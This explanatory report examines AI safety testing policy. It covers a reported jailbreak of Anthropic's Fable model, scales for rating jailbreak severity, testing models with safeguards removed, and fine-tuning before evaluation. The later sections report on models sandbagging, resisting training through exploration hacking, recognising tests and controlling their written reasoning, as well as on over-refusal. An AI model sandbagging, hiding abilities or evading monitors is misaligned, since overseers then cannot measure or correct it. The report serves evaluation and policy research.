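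Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The second prediction proved correct, because the new classifier interrupted routine coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic's retests are convincing about the results in the Amazon paper but less so about the bypass, because the researchers had tried it on flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. If a small model can find every flaw in a test, the test can't show whether Fable would have found harder ones through the same bypass. Moussouris's own argument adds to this concern. If the ability to repair code can't be separated from the ability to find its weaknesses, the same requests about code with an obscure flaw might have produced a result that no weaker model could.

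To settle the matter, testers could have used the bypass on the hard tasks that separate Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8, such as the Firefox test, and compared the scores. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. The government hasn't published the tasks or the results, which could justify the order or undermine it.

### Does any breach count?

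The two sides were partly applying different rules to the same finding. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That reasoning depends on the ability behind the safeguards and on whether anyone has got past them. Anthropic compared what got through the safeguards with what people could already get elsewhere. A third possibility is to measure what got through against a fixed threshold, regardless of what other models can do.

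| Rule | What a regulator has to measure | Result for the Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any breach of a very capable model | Ability without safeguards, and whether a bypass exists | Act |
| Act if the jailbreak unlocks enough ability | The jailbroken score against a fixed threshold | Probably no action, since even Haiku 4.5 could do the most advanced part |
| Act if the jailbreak adds enough to existing tools | The jailbroken score minus the best score available elsewhere | No action, if Anthropic's retests are right |

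On the published facts, the Amazon finding was minor whether measured by absolute ability or by marginal capability gain. Only a rule that counts any breach would have taken Fable offline, so the dispute doesn't seem to be about which of those two measures to use.

There is a decent case for such a rule when a model is dangerous enough. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within two days of the release. The first reported bypass is unlikely to be the worst one possible, and criminals and foreign intelligence services don't report theirs. Careful researchers also demonstrate bypasses on harmless or already public material, so their demonstrations tend to look minor. If regulators always waited for proof that a jailbreak gave attackers something new, that proof might come only from an attack.

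Anthropic answers that it deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that Fable responds only to those that look clearly safe. It calls this a safety margin, which is a margin in the filter, not in the threshold. A jailbreak that only gets Fable to answer requests within this margin doesn't show that the filter fails to block dangerous ones. In the company's view, every Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June was of this minor kind.

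FAR.AI's July result gives that view some support, but the researchers tested Fable after Anthropic had added the new classifier, and they didn't try adaptive attacks. The UK institute's work before launch is evidence against it, at least for expert attackers. A small breach is some evidence that a larger one is possible, and the right response is to investigate whether it is.

Counting every breach would also give developers a bad incentive. Fable refused a request that GPT-5.5 would have answered without any bypass. A strict rule would put Anthropic in violation for guarding that behaviour imperfectly, but not OpenAI for leaving it unguarded. The easiest way to avoid violations would be to shrink the filter's margin. Anthropic later narrowed that margin for ordinary reasons. Fable 5.1 allows source-code searches, so much of what counted as a jailbreak in June is now permitted.

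Officials could limit the damage by applying the rule only to models at or above the level of Mythos, as they said they were doing. That would address Anthropic's warning about the whole industry only for a while, because competitors were close behind. In April, Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated corporate cyberattack in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs each are too few to show whether either model was better. By early July, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it discussed the release with the government.

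### What a marginal rule leaves out

That comparison arguably supports Anthropic's case more than its own retests do. GPT-5.5 was already public, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a difficult attack, and had been broken with a universal jailbreak after six hours of work. An attacker who could do the same would have had less reason to jailbreak Fable. However, Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and did roughly ten times better than Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test, so a jailbreak that reached its full ability could still have added a great deal to what attackers could do.

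A regulator who subtracts what existing tools can already do must decide which tools to include. If a rival's jailbroken model counts, every company is excused for poor safeguards once one company has them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI jailbroke for a few hundred dollars or less, would set the baseline for products whose makers had spent far more on protection.

The baseline also rises with each release. Suppose a regulator acts only when a jailbroken model beats the best available tool by 10 points, and the best tool today scores 10%. A new model scores 18% under a jailbreak, a gain of only 8 points, so the regulator doesn't act and 18% becomes the new baseline. After four more releases with 8-point gains, attackers have a tool that scores 50%. No developer has triggered the rule, although the last model has reached the fixed 50% threshold from the earlier example.

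A regulator could partly solve this problem by holding the baseline constant for a year at a time, or by counting only tools that nobody can withdraw, such as open-weight models. The second option seems fairer to the public, because a developer can repair a hosted rival with a bad jailbreak but not a model that people have already downloaded. The Amazon finding would probably have passed even this stricter test, because it was reproduced by Kimi K2.7, which the open letter lists among commercial and open-source alternatives.

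An absolute threshold avoids the rising baseline, but once free tools exceed the threshold, withdrawing one more product inconveniences its users and barely slows an attacker. It seems better to use absolute ability to judge how much protection society needs overall, and marginal gain to judge whether switching off a particular model will help.

### Two scales for severity

Shortly after Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four criteria: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

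CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on June 26, while Fable was still offline: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Hayum wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and then assess it. The two proposals overlap a good deal. Applying them to the public accounts of the Amazon finding gives roughly the following scores.

| Question | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's axis | Estimated score for the Amazon finding |
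|---|---|---|---|
| How much does it give an attacker? | Capability gain | Unlocks | None on Anthropic's scale and low on CNAS's, because weaker models reproduced the results |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| How long and complex is the work it allows? | No equivalent | Depth | Low to medium: several steps, with people doing some of them by hand |
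| How easily does it become an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No direct equivalent | Low to medium: simple requests, but further manual work |
| Who could find or copy it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | High: ordinary requests, which researchers found within two days |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that lasts through hundreds of steps of autonomous work poses a much greater hacking risk than one that yields a single answer. Anthropic's "ease of weaponisation" separates skill at using AI models from skill at hacking more clearly than CNAS does. CNAS's "unlocks" combines how dangerous an output is with how much danger it adds to what is already available. Its low end includes both mild content and abilities that are already available, and its high end requires severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.

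The larger difference is in how the scores combine. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that adds no capability gets CJS-0, the lowest score, however broad or easy to find it is. The Amazon finding would therefore score CJS-0. CNAS gives no formula for combining its axes, so an official using them could still worry about how easily the bypass would spread.

If the capability score is above zero, Anthropic adds the four scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists some of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a simple database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0. If one test had shown that the Amazon bypass gave even a small advantage over existing tools, its high discoverability would have counted, and the finding would probably have moved up at least one level. Because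 so much depends on the capability score, it matters who measures it, and in June Anthropic measured it for its own model.

The capability score also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but the same output today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring makes sense for deciding which report to fix first, but a law that used it would have the rising baseline described above.

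Adding scores can also rank a devastating jailbreak known only to one discreet team below a milder one that is widely shared online, because the secret one gets no points for discoverability. Anthropic allows for this by letting reviewers raise the level set by the total, but not lower it. They can raise it when, for instance, a single output is dangerous enough by itself or no quick fix exists. Moussouris claimed that nobody could fix the Amazon bypass, which, if correct, would have been a reason to rate it higher.

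No government appears to have adopted either scale. In mid-June the White House and Anthropic began drafting their own joint framework, according to the Miami Herald's (2026) summary of Politico's reporting. The framework was to cover how far an attacker had got past the safeguards, what abilities this exposed and what the consequences would be, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of the same reporting. In late November Anthropic still described the industry scale on its page as an early draft.

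The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework may contain a severity scale. Until officials publish it, a developer whose model has been jailbroken cannot know whether they will consider what the attacker gained or only whether the jailbreak succeeded.

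## The case for testing with the safeguards removed

A rating based on known jailbreaks depends on how hard people have attacked a model so far. Testing a version that doesn't refuse avoids this problem. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Safeguards can also be expected to fail for someone, whether through a jailbreak or because a thief copies the weights. On this argument, the threshold should apply to what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The developer would take its safeguards into account afterwards, when it decides whether and how to release the model.

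If safeguards counted when deciding whether a model crosses the threshold, adding them could remove the requirement to have them. Suppose a law requires strong filters on any model that scores above 50% on a capability test, and testers leave the filters on. The developer adds filters, the score falls to 2%, and the law no longer requires them. If testers turn the filters off instead, the law keeps requiring them for as long as the model has the underlying capability.

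### What refusals hide

In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with other leading models. On a test about laboratory work with especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, so it would have scored below 10% if refusals counted as wrong answers. On the questions it answered, it did better than GPT-5.5. Counting refusals as wrong would understate Opus 4's ability, but counting only the questions it answered may overstate it, because the model may have refused the harder ones.

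GPT-5.5 often refused SecureBio's protein-design tasks, even with OpenAI's content filter off, so SecureBio could conclude little from the few runs that remained. In some runs the model announced a refusal and then did part or all of the work anyway, so scoring every refusal as zero would have understated what it could do.

Refusals can also hide progress between models. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests, but with safeguards the two performed about equally, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8. A regulator who saw only the results with safeguards would have missed the improvement.

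### The safety gap in Llama 3

FAR.AI tried to measure how much capability safeguards hide in models of different sizes. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's 2024 Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They gave each model the same two tests before and after removing its safeguards.

One was a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, so it measures knowledge separately from willingness. The other consisted of 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and an automated grader judged whether the model had complied or refused. The researchers multiplied accuracy by the compliance rate to get a score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between that score before and after removal:

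gap = (accuracy × compliance after removal) − (accuracy × compliance before removal)

The table uses the results for versions that the researchers had trained further to remove refusals. The gaps follow from the published figures.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after removal | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 32 points |
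| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 45 points |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 53 points |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 49 points |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 65 points |

With safeguards on, the largest of Meta's models scored about 3 points and the smallest about 1, so a regulator would have seen almost no difference between them. Without safeguards, they scored 68 and 33. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy at any model size, which suggests that Meta's safety training had suppressed the models' answers without removing their knowledge.

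The 70-billion-parameter model breaks the trend because its safeguards were weaker. An earlier model of the same size, Llama 3.1, complied with 39% of the dangerous requests before its safeguards were removed, and the gap between its scores before and after removal was only 34 points. A small gap can mean either that a model has little dangerous knowledge or that its safeguards were weak, so the score after removal is more useful for a threshold.

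The gap also grows with model size partly because removing the safeguards worked more completely on the larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose about 1.5-fold and compliance after removal about 1.4-fold. If every altered model had complied with every request, the gap would still have grown, but by less, from 56 points to 82.

The score is only a rough proxy for danger. It is calculated as if a model would be as accurate on a request for help with a weapon as on a multiple-choice question, where guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the score may overstate the danger if models are worse at the dangerous questions. They found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but results from two model families from 2024 can't establish a general law.

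The 2026 results compare individual models rather than a range of sizes, so they don't show whether the trend continues. But the gap can still be large. In the Firefox test, for example, there was a tenfold difference between Mythos 5 and Fable's fallback model.

### Why theft sets the baseline

Safeguards can fail through fine-tuning as well as jailbreaks. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and Bowen and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google placed no restrictions on the data customers could use to fine-tune Gemini 1.5. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only safe responses, its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86%.

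Insiders could also misuse a model. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers show that even malicious employees couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe. To show this, developers have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

The strongest reason to test a model without its safeguards is that its weights could be stolen. A thief avoids the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring. The stolen model still has its trained refusals, but the thief can spend as long as necessary removing them, and the developer cannot patch the copy.

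Ordinary criminals may well be unlikely to steal a very large model or to have the hardware to run it. Governments are a greater concern, and the security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. It also left out about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That reasoning only works if the tests show what the model can do without safeguards, since the attackers would have the model without them.

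The unguarded score also helps determine how much security a model needs against theft. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons, version 3.4 recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For known weapons, it recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft. A score measured with filters on can't show which of these a model needs, because better filters don't make its weights less useful to a thief.

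### Making a model that does not refuse

Bowen and colleagues say a model without mitigations should comply with every request it is able to fulfil and be at least as capable as the released model on harmless subjects. A helpful-only model is an attempt to meet both conditions.

A copy saved before the developer taught the model to refuse may not be suitable for testing what the model can do without safeguards. If the model learned to use tools and stick with long tasks during the same stage of training, the earlier copy will lack those skills too. It might agree to write an exploit and then fail because it can't operate the software, and testers would record an inability that the released model doesn't have.

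Testing a base model, the raw model that developers later train into an assistant, may not remove the refusals either. In experiments reported in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from two research fellowship programmes, researchers taught several base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics problems. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, although the researchers had not trained them to.

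Developers may have to train a separate helpful-only version, either alongside the product or from a finished model. This costs money, and the resulting model differs from the one on sale, so testers have to check that it is a good substitute.

### How the substitute can mislead

Some helpful-only models still refuse harmful prompts. The same study tested helpful-only versions of three Claude models. The one based on Sonnet 4.5 refused often, and the one based on Opus 4.5 refused occasionally. A tester who assumed that helpful-only models never refuse could mistake these refusals for a lack of skill.

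Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot. The researchers assigned models a goal and gave them simple arithmetic problems, along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognised the set-up as a test and ignored it. This shows that training a model to comply can change more than its refusals, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's published scores are too low, because most capability tests don't assign a conflicting goal.

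Better training helped with some of these problems. The researchers wrote a description of how a helpful-only model should behave and trained models on questions about it. These models were more consistent and showed less unrelated bad behaviour than models trained only to comply. But when the researchers also trained them on synthetic documents based on the description, the models underperformed on the arithmetic test more often, sometimes without being assigned a goal.

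A helpful-only model can also lose skill. In FAR.AI's study, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply cut the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 73%. A tester who used only the multiple-choice test would have missed the damage. The largest model lost just 5 points. After the training, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy fell from 51% to 45% and its compliance from 74% to 51%, so the version with its safeguards supposedly removed looked less dangerous than the original.

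Excessive agreeableness could distort trials with human participants. Most of the helpful-only models in the 2026 study went along with users who expressed delusions. If a novice in a laboratory trial proposes a step that won't work, such a model might encourage the mistake where the ordinary model would have corrected it. The trial would then understate how much the model could help.

Testers may also examine a version from a different point in training. Some results in OpenAI's system card for o1, published in December 2024, came from an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI employee known as Roon, who wrote that the released version should be better than that checkpoint. The card may therefore have understated the capabilities of the model users received.

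Testing can also overestimate capability. If a developer weakens a model's cyber skills late in training, a helpful-only version made before that step will keep abilities the product has lost. Its score would then overstate even what a thief could get from the released weights.

For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on a helpful-only version and several other snapshots, and reported the highest score on each test. This gives some protection against leftover refusals and lost skill, because one poor version can't lower the result. It also introduces a small upward bias, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true score. If five snapshots all had a true score of 45% and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, the highest would average about 48.5%. For a safety test, overestimating capability is probably better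 than underestimating it.

Reading the transcripts is another check. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage saying that, for Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only snapshot, and had another Claude model grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Testers can also compare the helpful-only and released versions on harmless tasks, where both should do equally well. Even a substitute that passes these checks may show less capability than an attacker could get by training the model on the dangerous task itself.

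### Does an unguarded score exaggerate the danger?

The helpful-only version's score shows how much the safeguards have to prevent, and in most company frameworks a high score leads to a requirement for safeguards rather than a ban on release. The main objection is that the score overstates the danger to the public, because almost nobody outside the company can use that version. This is correct, but the score isn't meant to measure public danger.

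Anthropic released Opus 5 on this basis. The model scored 59% on a virology test where human experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic treats it as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. It was released with filters, limits on who can bypass them, a bounty programme for jailbreaks and security controls on the weights. Anthropic judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from such weapons "low but still not negligible".

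OpenAI does much the same. In August 2026 it updated ChatGPT for free and paying users with versions of GPT-5.6 that it treats as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. A year earlier it had applied the High level to its ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This classification, which OpenAI described as a precaution, activated the safeguards for that level.

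Even under Anthropic's stricter former policy, a high score did not by itself ban a model. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development and deployment only if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level.

When crossing the threshold triggers a duty to add safeguards, it makes sense to err towards a high score. If testers overestimate a model, the developer spends money on filters it didn't need, and some customers get unnecessary refusals. If they underestimate it, a dangerous model may go on sale with weak protection. The first mistake is usually easier to correct, but it still causes problems. Fable's original filters, for example, diverted many harmless questions from biologists.

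Treating a model as over the threshold also makes its exact score less important. Anthropic says this of models for which it already has the necessary protections, but it holds only up to the level of danger those protections cover. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 falls short of its higher threshold for novel weapons. If Anthropic's tests had missed enough ability to change that conclusion, the model would be on sale with protections meant for a lesser danger.

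### When a high score means a ban

The reply fails if a law bases a ban or recall on the score a model gets without its safeguards. That score then determines whether the public may use the product at all, even though it reflects none of the differences between the product and the tested version. The proposed MONITOR Act could have this effect if its regulator refused approval on raw capability alone. The public could then lose the whole product because the regulator overestimated the model.

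An unguarded score is a particularly poor basis for recalling a model. The weights don't change after release, so a model that is over the threshold months later was usually over it at launch too, unless testers have since found better ways to draw out its abilities. The more common change is that someone has got past the safeguards. To decide whether to withdraw the product, a regulator needs to know how badly the safeguards failed, and the unguarded score gives only an upper limit on what the attacker could have obtained from that version.

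The risk of theft doesn't justify such a rule. Recalling a product doesn't retrieve a stolen copy, and the developer may still hold the original weights on the same servers after customers lose access. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company couldn't protect a model adequately by other means, it would withdraw the product to deal with misuse by customers, but delete the weights to deal with theft. A government worried about theft would do better to require stronger security before release.

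For open-weight models, a high score for the helpful-only version may justify a ban on release, because the developer can't make people keep its safeguards. That score is a reasonable estimate, and perhaps an underestimate, of the capability the public would receive. Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that a model might be unable to pass the policy's safeguard tests if the company released the weights.

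## The case for fine-tuning the model before testing

A helpful-only version will attempt a dangerous task, but its developer may never have trained it to do that task well. An attacker who had the weights could do that training. Supporters of the strictest kind of testing therefore want developers to remove a model's refusals and train it on the dangerous task before comparing its score with a threshold. In the invented example, the extra training raises the score from 58% to 66%.

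There are two reasons to fine-tune a model before testing it. Someone outside the company may train it further after release. The model may also have abilities that it doesn't show when testers simply ask for them, even if it never refuses. Fine-tuning can bring out these hidden abilities, but it can also teach new skills, and testers can't tell from the resulting score how much is due to each.

### When a test result is an upper bound

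The AI safety group Redwood Research examines both reasons in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* The paper treats a capability test as an attempt to establish an upper limit on the harm a model could do in a particular setting. Developers can't observe future attackers or how a model will behave once deployed, so they test with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous.

When testers stand in for human attackers, the main question is whether they have more labour and skill than the attackers. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. But training methods keep improving, and no company can stand in for every researcher who might work on a model. If the model stays on the company's servers, testers can repeat their tests as methods improve, and the company can respond to what they find.

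A stand-in is harder to find for a model that may be hiding what it can do. Redwood Research compares prompting a helpful-only model, which is convenient because one version works for many tests, with fine-tuning a separate version for each dangerous ability.

To justify relying on prompting, a developer first lists the reasons a model might do worse in a test than in real use. The model might be sandbagging, have some remaining aversion to harm, or imitate how a person would do the task when another approach would work better. The developer then argues that helpful-only training removes any of these habits that appear across many tasks, because they would also appear during that training. Finally, the developer argues that the remaining reasons are unlikely to apply.

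The argument fails if a model sandbags on only the few tasks that matter most, because helpful-only training might never include those tasks. A developer would then need other evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, such as evidence that it can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does worse on harder problems in the usual way. When Redwood published its analysis, it believed that models were incapable of such targeted sandbagging and that prompting was enough.

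To rely on fine-tuning, a developer splits the tasks into a training set and a test set. The argument is that a model that would sandbag on the test tasks would also sandbag on the training tasks, and that training would remove this behaviour by penalising it.

With few tasks, the first step can fail by chance. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and randomly put five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set, in which case the training may not stop the sandbagging.

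The training signal can also be too weak. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy correct examples, but it may be more capable than the people who wrote them or work best in a different way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one using its own methods. A model might also recognise that it didn't write the examples, copy them faithfully in training and go on sandbagging elsewhere.

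Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model make its own attempts and rewarding the good ones. But if the model never tries a good approach, there is nothing to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking when the model does it deliberately.

Redwood also discusses gradient hacking, a speculative strategy in which a model interferes with its own training, but it worries more about ordinary failures. For example, good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Redwood concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

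### Models locked with a password

Testers struggle to check whether training recovers a model's hidden ability, because they rarely know how much is hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this in 2024 by hiding the ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the better performance without the password. They knew how much ability there was to recover because they could also test each model with the password.

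With supervised fine-tuning, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains less information than a full written answer. Training on one subject often recovered performance in others too, even when the researchers had given each subject its own password.

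When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from a weaker one that made many mistakes, its performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many answers they used. They point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 was the more capable model, those tests might have missed some of its abilities.

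When the task was to explain the flaw in a piece of code, even good demonstrations never restored the locked model's full performance. The model had learned this skill through a form of reinforcement learning and probably couldn't imitate the reference answers well.

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but only if the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. The method did much worse in mathematics, because the locked models imitated a model that rarely solved a problem and so gave few good answers to reward.

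The researchers built these locks on a simple rule, and a model that hides ability for its own reasons might do so in a more complicated way. In a small-scale check, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later. The experiments also measured only the recovery of ability that the right prompt could already reveal, not how much new ability an attacker could add with a long training run.

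### Sandbagging in newer models

Models have become better at recognising tests since then. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously reasoned about being in an alignment test. A model has to recognise tests to sandbag only on them, though it can recognise a test without sandbagging.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could reason explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about their situation, though they were less inclined to act on that reasoning. Developers can therefore no longer safely assume that a model couldn't think of sandbagging. That assumption was part of the case for relying on prompts.

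Monitoring provides some reassurance, but it may become less reliable. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, yet the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Training has continued to recover hidden ability in most experiments since 2025. The clearest comparison of testing with and without training is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to find those two. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly when it used prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and two when it could also train the models.

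The team did badly at identifying the sandbagging models, but after fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task, both models performed at least as well on that task as they did with their passwords. Training them to stop refusing did not raise either model's scores and usually lowered them. This is direct evidence that a helpful-only version can still sandbag.

The demonstration had to come from the task being tested. One of the two models sandbagged only on a set of hacking puzzles, and training it on other subjects barely raised its hacking score. If a model sandbags only on cyber tasks, a tester has to train it on those tasks to measure its cyber skills.

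Taylor and colleagues also found that training could raise a score by more than the model had been hiding. The model that sandbagged on hacking puzzles improved by about 35 points after one demonstration but by only 13 with its password. One of the honest models gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A tester who sees a score rise from 45% to 55% therefore can't tell whether the model had been hiding that ability or learned it during training. The difference hardly matters when assessing what an attacker with the weights could get out of the model. It matters more for a hosted product, because the version customers use doesn't have the newly taught ability.

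Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning. On a programming benchmark, their locked model passed about 65% of tests in normal use but only about 20% when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning failed to raise the lower figure when the lock was strong. Supervised fine-tuning on a smaller model's solutions, filtered for quality, restored full performance in about 100 training steps. This suggests that demonstrations don't have to come from a stronger model as long as they are correct. The researchers had expected supervised training to work because the locks were fairly simple, and they warn that better-hidden locks might survive it.

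Changing the weights may not always be necessary. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set a few of a model's internal signals, while it was answering, to the values they take when the model answers honestly. On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. The method was less reliable for writing code, and it failed on models that had gone through circuit-breaking, a safety technique that scrambles a model's internal processing when it starts on certain material.

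Le and colleagues still regard fine-tuning as the most reliable method that alters a model's weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach. However, in all of these experiments the researchers created the sandbagging themselves, mostly in models much smaller than today's leading ones. The results are good evidence that a small amount of the right training removes simple forms of sandbagging, but they don't establish that it would work on a frontier model that developed the behaviour on its own.

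### Open-weight models and OpenAI's worst-case test

The case for fine-tuning before a test is strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model for any purpose, even with methods discovered after the company's tests.

OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained the larger model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without reducing its general ability. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at cyberattacks. The biology version learned to use a web browser, and the cyber version practised on 264 hacking puzzles.

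"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This excludes some governments, but the attacker is still much more capable than the novice assumed in many biological threat scenarios.

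Wallace and colleagues compared the trained versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. In biology, they also compared the trained versions with open-weight models from other companies.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | 1 point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
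| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
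| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used these results. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that even the fine-tuned versions had not reached High capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings supported the release, and OpenAI published the weights of the original models but not the fine-tuned versions.

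On one test of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version trained not to refuse did better than human experts, who scored about 20%.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The cyber tests isolate the effect of task-specific training better, because the original model never refused them and gained little from browsing. Training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. The other methods OpenAI tried, including supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions, added no more than four points.

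Wallace and colleagues think the gain was small because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. When it failed at hacking, the cause was usually a general weakness, such as poor time management or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Training on a dangerous task may therefore add little if the developer has already trained the model heavily on similar skills. This is a fair argument against assuming that fine-tuning always raises the score far above the helpful-only model's, but a developer can know that the gain is small only by measuring it.

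The cyber result also bears on sandbagging. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, but Jang and colleagues, who based one of their experiments on OpenAI's biology test, found that their strongly locked models could resist it. If gpt-oss had been hiding cyber skills in the same way, supervised fine-tuning would probably have revealed them, but it revealed none. A developer who used only reinforcement learning would lack that check.

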